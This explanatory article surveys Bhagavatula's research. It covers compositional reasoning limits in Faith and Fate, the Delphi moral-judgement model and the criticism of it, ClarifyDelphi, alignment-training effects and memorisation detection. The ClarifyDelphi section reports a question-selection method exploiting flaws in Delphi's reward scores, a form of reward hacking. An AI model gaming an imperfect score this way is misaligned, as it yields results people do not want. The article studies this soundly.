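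Some digits of an answer also take very little computation. The last digit of 343 depends only on the 7 and the 9, so a model can learn it as a simple association. Models often got the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. In one test with four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one mistake in the written steps.

This evidence is correlational, because the team couldn't see inside the models. It fits pattern matching well, but it doesn't rule out that the models had also learned something more general.

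The paper also gives a mathematical argument. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it would get through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

For steps that build on each other, the result also depends on c, the highest probability that a model gets back on track after a mistake. Over a long problem, the upper limit on its success rate approaches

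c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assume that c, the chance of recovering from a mistake, is much smaller than ε, the chance of making one, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right answer by luck. The limit is then close to zero. But if a model makes mistakes 1% of the time and recovers from them 9% of the time, the limit is 90%, so the argument is much weaker for a model that checks its work.

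Dziri and colleagues recommended adding ways for models to plan and to revise their answers. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, go back over it, or run a program to do the arithmetic. Salimi and colleagues found that their training made a small model, with 7 billion parameters, more likely to identify an error in its reasoning and change direction. Dziri and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, so their results don't show that today's models have the same limits.

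### The regular co-authors

Choi and Ronan Le Bras, another AI2 researcher, co-authored ATOMIC and all five of the later papers described in detail here. Keisuke Sakaguchi, the first author of WinoGrande, also worked on the abductive reasoning paper and I2D2. Jena Hwang co-authored both distillation papers and *Faith and Fate*. News of Choi's departure from AI2 came in 2024, and no evidence connects it with Bhagavatula's.

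## What has Bhagavatula's work contributed to machine ethics and alignment?

Bhagavatula's main work in machine ethics, the attempt to build moral considerations into AI systems, is on two related systems. Delphi predicts how people would judge an everyday action, and ClarifyDelphi generates questions about the missing fact that would most change the judgement. Delphi matched the opinions of American crowd workers well, but it also rated genocide as "okay" if it creates jobs, and critics objected to the whole approach. Bhagavatula also co-wrote papers on what alignment training changes in a model and on how outsiders can tell what a commercial model has memorised.

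### Delphi

Delphi first appeared in October 2021, in a paper with Bhagavatula as third of ten authors. He was still third when the 2022 revision listed 15. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes training Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million examples that each pair a short description of a situation with a judgement.

Most of the examples come from Social Chemistry, an earlier dataset. Crowd workers read about everyday situations, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and wrote rules of thumb, for example, that it's rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Smaller datasets added short moral stories, clear-cut cases of right and wrong, and offensive social media posts.

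The 1.7 million examples represent far fewer separate human opinions. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb but supplies more than 1.4 million of the examples, because the team reused the rules as statements, as questions, with extra background, and with the judgement reversed.

Delphi takes three kinds of input. For an action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", it returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase like "it's bad". For a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", it returns agreement or disagreement. For a pair of actions, it picks the more acceptable one, although the public demo later dropped that option.

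The team built Delphi by fine-tuning UNICORN, their group's commonsense model, which is a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters. Starting from UNICORN instead of plain T5 raised the score on the main two-way test only from 93.3% to 93.5%, although the team had expected everyday knowledge to help with moral judgements.

The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last column, three crowd workers judged whether each written answer was plausible, and the majority decided.

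| System | Action: good, discretionary or bad | Action: bad or not | Statement: agree or disagree | Written answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-3, 30 examples in the prompt | 49.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | 68.1 | – |
| Always the most common answer | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 | – |

The paper's introduction compares 92.8% for Delphi with 60.2% for GPT-3, but these figures measure different things. The 92.8% is for written answers, while the 60.2% matches the average of GPT-3's two-way scores when given no examples (52.3% and 68.1%). When given 30 examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8% on written answers, 10 points below Delphi. Delphi had also trained on over a million examples from the same collection as the test.

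The team wrote 259 situations by hand, adding or changing the context step by step, which gave a better test of whether Delphi had learned something general. Delphi got 88.7% right. The team reports a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3, but that figure is for GPT-3 given 30 examples. GPT-3 did better with three examples, getting 75.4% right, which reduces Delphi's lead to 13.3 points.

These situations test defeasible judgement, which further facts can strengthen or overturn. Delphi responds "it's wrong" to "killing a bear" but "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child". Bhagavatula had worked on the idea before Delphi, as fourth of eight authors on *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020), which looked at how new facts support or weaken an inference.

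### Errors and biases

Small, irrelevant changes of wording could alter Delphi's verdict. Practising drums was "okay" at 12:15 pm and "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Delphi judged correctly that killing a cute bear was wrong, but misjudged killing an ugly one. The genocide example shows a related fault, in which a phrase that usually goes with good actions affected the verdict more than the terrible action it described.

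Delphi's judgments reflected some cultural differences, but not reliably. It rated kissing on the cheek as a greeting as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people consider it unclean. It also made mistakes with idioms, such as rating telling someone to "break a leg" as rude.

To measure social bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every answer that contradicted a statement as bias, and 1.3% of Delphi's answers did. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may reflect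 rights that poor or homeless people lack in practice.

This test probably understates the problem, because it uses formal statements of principle. Visitors to the public demo easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required visitors to accept terms and conditions before asking anything. Illegal acts were another weak point. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of whether being in a hurry excuses running a red light.

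To improve the model, the team chose about 78,000 questions that visitors had asked the demo, most of them about race, gender or other identities, and had crowd workers correct Delphi's answers. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on these corrections. Its answers disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, down from 1.3% for Delphi, and it was about as accurate as before on the original test.

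### Delphi as part of other systems

Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a component that could make other AI systems behave better, which is its closest connection to alignment. They oppose using it as a source of moral advice.

In one experiment, GPT-2 wrote five possible next sentences for a story, and Delphi scored the story with each one added. The program kept the sentence with the best score, or chose at random if several scored very highly, and repeated the process. Raters gave these stories higher marks for qualities such as care and fairness than stories steered the same way by a sentiment classifier, and the quality of the writing was about the same. A follow-up project used Delphi to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions in text adventures.

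Delphi was also a useful starting point for detecting hate speech. After further training on 400 examples from one benchmark, it had an F1 score of 82.3, compared with 79.1 for T5 with the same training.

### Does predicting moral opinion amount to prescribing it?

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) criticised Delphi the month after it appeared. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the critique to any model that generates moral judgements.

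The Delphi team calls its model descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think without endorsing those views. Talat and colleagues reply that a survey describes opinion, but Delphi takes a new situation and outputs a verdict such as "it's wrong". On this view, a moral verdict is a claim about what people ought to do, so a model that produces verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers intend.

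Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight comes close because the ox has a true weight. Moral questions have no answer that anyone can check similarly, so the average often reflects the status quo. For example, prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on opinion there could turn it into a moral rule. Societies came to reject slavery through argument and dissent, but nobody can argue with a model about its verdict, a problem Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

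In the 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues answer that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has done so since 1981. Treating Delphi's answers as correct would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues don't make.

The Delphi team also defends starting from judgements that conflict. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for shared principles in many people's judgements of particular cases, and Delphi's training follows that idea. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should correct those judgements. This method, called reflective equilibrium, exists to resolve conflicts, so it is normal for them to be there at the start. The team takes no side on whether moral truth exists, but suggests that if it does, averaging many judgements might get closer to it, as with guesses at the number of marbles in a jar.

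The point about conflicting judgements is good, although the team accepts that Delphi doesn't carry out the correction Rawls had in mind. The comparison with a survey is weaker. The team gives "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive claim and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a prescriptive one, and Delphi's answers have the second form. A survey also reports how many people disagreed, while Delphi's written answer gives a single verdict. A model that estimated what share of American raters would call an action wrong would avoid much of the objection, and the team lists something similar as future work.

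Talat and colleagues also objected that the training data mixes moral judgements with health advice, so drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is judged "bad". In the source datasets that recorded who the crowd workers were, most were white and lived in the US. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a harmful verdict, since no single person holds the view that the model outputs. Talat and colleagues would prefer ordinary safety measures, which protect people without moral reasoning by the machine, as a seat belt does.

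### The 2025 version

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Bhagavatula is third of 18 authors, and a note credits him, Ronan Le Bras, Jenny Liang and Sydney Levine with equal contributions. The paper, accepted in December 2024, lists him at ChipStack AI, so he may have moved there some months before publication.

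The new version is more careful about whose moral judgments Delphi predicts. The abstract specifies US participants, and the text describes the crowd workers as mostly educated and white. The new version also defends the broad mix of training data, citing research in moral psychology that finds no clear line between moral rules and social conventions. This addresses the critics' objection about etiquette but not their objection about allergies.

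It adds comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples in the prompt, against 92.8% for Delphi. GPT-3 had scored higher than both when given 30 examples, so some of the gap may be because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weren't shown how the crowd workers tended to answer. All of these models are now several generations old.

Matching crowd workers' judgements is a limited test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. They warn that existing tests focus on matching human judgements and may not show whether a model can reason about moral questions.

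The largest addition is a hybrid system that combines Delphi with written rules. It works in four steps:

1. Break an event into its parts and paraphrase it. "Shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Collect a verdict on each piece from Delphi, and more verdicts from ten moral principles, such as a rule against killing.
3. Link the verdicts in a graph that marks which ones contradict each other.
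4. Find the set of verdicts that best satisfies the links, and read the final judgement from it.

For mass genocide "to achieve a greater good", the graph shows a positive verdict on the greater good conflicting with negative verdicts on genocide and killing. Unlike with Delphi alone, a reader can see which verdicts the system kept and which it rejected. But the ten principles come from a single theory of common morality, so the researchers are now choosing some of the values themselves. They had the system learn from crowd judgements partly to avoid making that choice.

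### ClarifyDelphi

Talat and colleagues had also objected that Delphi judges situations with almost no context. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) cite this critique in *ClarifyDelphi* and try to get the missing context by asking for it. Bhagavatula was the last of seven authors on the paper, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2023.

ClarifyDelphi learns to ask questions whose answers could change a moral judgement. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is usually kind, but "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful question because the answer might be a colleague or a toddler. "When did you offer it?" is less useful, since few answers would change the judgement.

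The team began by collecting about 33,000 questions from crowd workers, who imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice. They fine-tuned a language model on these questions, then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns from a score. Each round of training works like this:

1. The model writes a question about a situation.
2. A second model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual judgement and one that should weaken it.
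3. A third model merges each answer into the situation, giving for example "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
4. Delphi estimates how likely each merged situation is to be bad, okay or good. The further apart the two sets of probabilities are, the higher the reward.

The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

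reward = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(j) × log(P(j) / M(j)) over the three verdicts j. The reward is zero when the two sets are identical.

As an invented example, suppose the probabilities of bad, okay and good are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the colleague, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the toddler. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.31. If asking about the time only changes the probabilities from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the reward is 0.007. Training therefore favours asking who got the coffee.

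The main test used 500 new situations. After removing irrelevant or uninformative questions, the team asked crowd workers whether they could think of an answer that would support their first judgement, and one that would reverse it. The last column below shows how often these answers changed Delphi's own judgement.

| Method | Both kinds of answer (%) | Reversing answer (%) | Supporting answer (%) | Delphi's verdict changed (%) |
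|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
| Always ask a "why" question | 37 | 41 | 60 | 22 |
| Write 14 questions, keep the one with the highest reward | 35 | 37 | 64 | 33 |
| Same model without reinforcement learning | 34 | 37 | 54 | 21 |

Reinforcement learning raised the main score from 34% to 44%. Simply asking "why?" was the next best method, which suggests that motives matter a great deal in these judgements.

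The method that wrote 14 questions scored best by Delphi's measure, but people found its questions less useful than ClarifyDelphi's. Always choosing the question with the highest reward apparently exploited mistakes in Delphi's probabilities. Pyatkin and colleagues similarly conclude that relying too much on one model's output can spread its errors. This is a common problem in alignment, where maximising an imperfect score can produce results that people don't want.

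ClarifyDelphi also inherits Delphi's cultural limits, since most of the people who wrote its training data were in the US too. The team stopped each conversation after three questions, because the merged descriptions got worse and the questions became repetitive.

### What alignment training changes

Bhagavatula was the seventh of eight authors on *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper on how instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change a language model. The team compared each word in aligned chatbots' answers with what the original model, before this training, would have written next. At most positions, the most likely next word was the same for both models. The differences were mostly in style, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers.

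This suggests that chatbots gain much of their knowledge before alignment training. The team then got good answers from untuned models by giving them a fixed prompt with as few as three example answers. In their tests, these prompted models matched or beat some aligned models.

A weakness of the word-by-word comparison is that the original model is given the chatbot's answer up to each word, so it only has to continue an answer that has already started well. A few different words at the beginning can determine whether a model helps with a dangerous request or refuses, even if nearly every later word is the same.

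### Finding out what a model has memorised

The March 2025 paper, on which Bhagavatula is eighth of nine authors, deals with transparency. Companies rarely disclose their training data, which makes it hard to check for copyrighted text or for test questions that a model has already seen. Ravichander and colleagues pick words from a passage that are hard to guess from context, such as a minor character's name. They hide these words one at a time and ask the model to fill them in. For fiction, they count a passage as memorised if the model gets at least two right.

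They measure how surprising a word is as −log P(word | context), or by how many other words would be more likely in its place. The probabilities come from BERT, which is small and so less likely to have memorised the passage. The method needs only the commercial model's answers.

In a test of GPT-4 on passages from novels, about 83% of the passages that the method flagged came from books the team treated as memorised, and it flagged 64% of the passages from those books. The usual method, which gives a model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original, was right only 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

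Results were weaker in a test that mixed 100 articles from *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI with 100 later CNN articles. For GPT-4, the most precise version flagged 20 articles, 14 of them from the lawsuit, and missed the other 86 lawsuit articles. For GPT-3.5, the usual method worked better.

A correct guess also doesn't prove that a company trained its model on the book itself. One of the paper's hidden words is "Silmarils", the jewels in Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*. A model could have learned that name from an encyclopedia or a fan site.

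### Bhagavatula's own statements

There is no confirmed public statement by Bhagavatula alone about Delphi, its critics or machine ethics. The replies to Talat and colleagues come from a paper with 15 authors, so they are weak evidence of his personal views. The closest is his CV, where he names the effects of alignment training as a research interest but takes no position on whether machines should make moral judgements.
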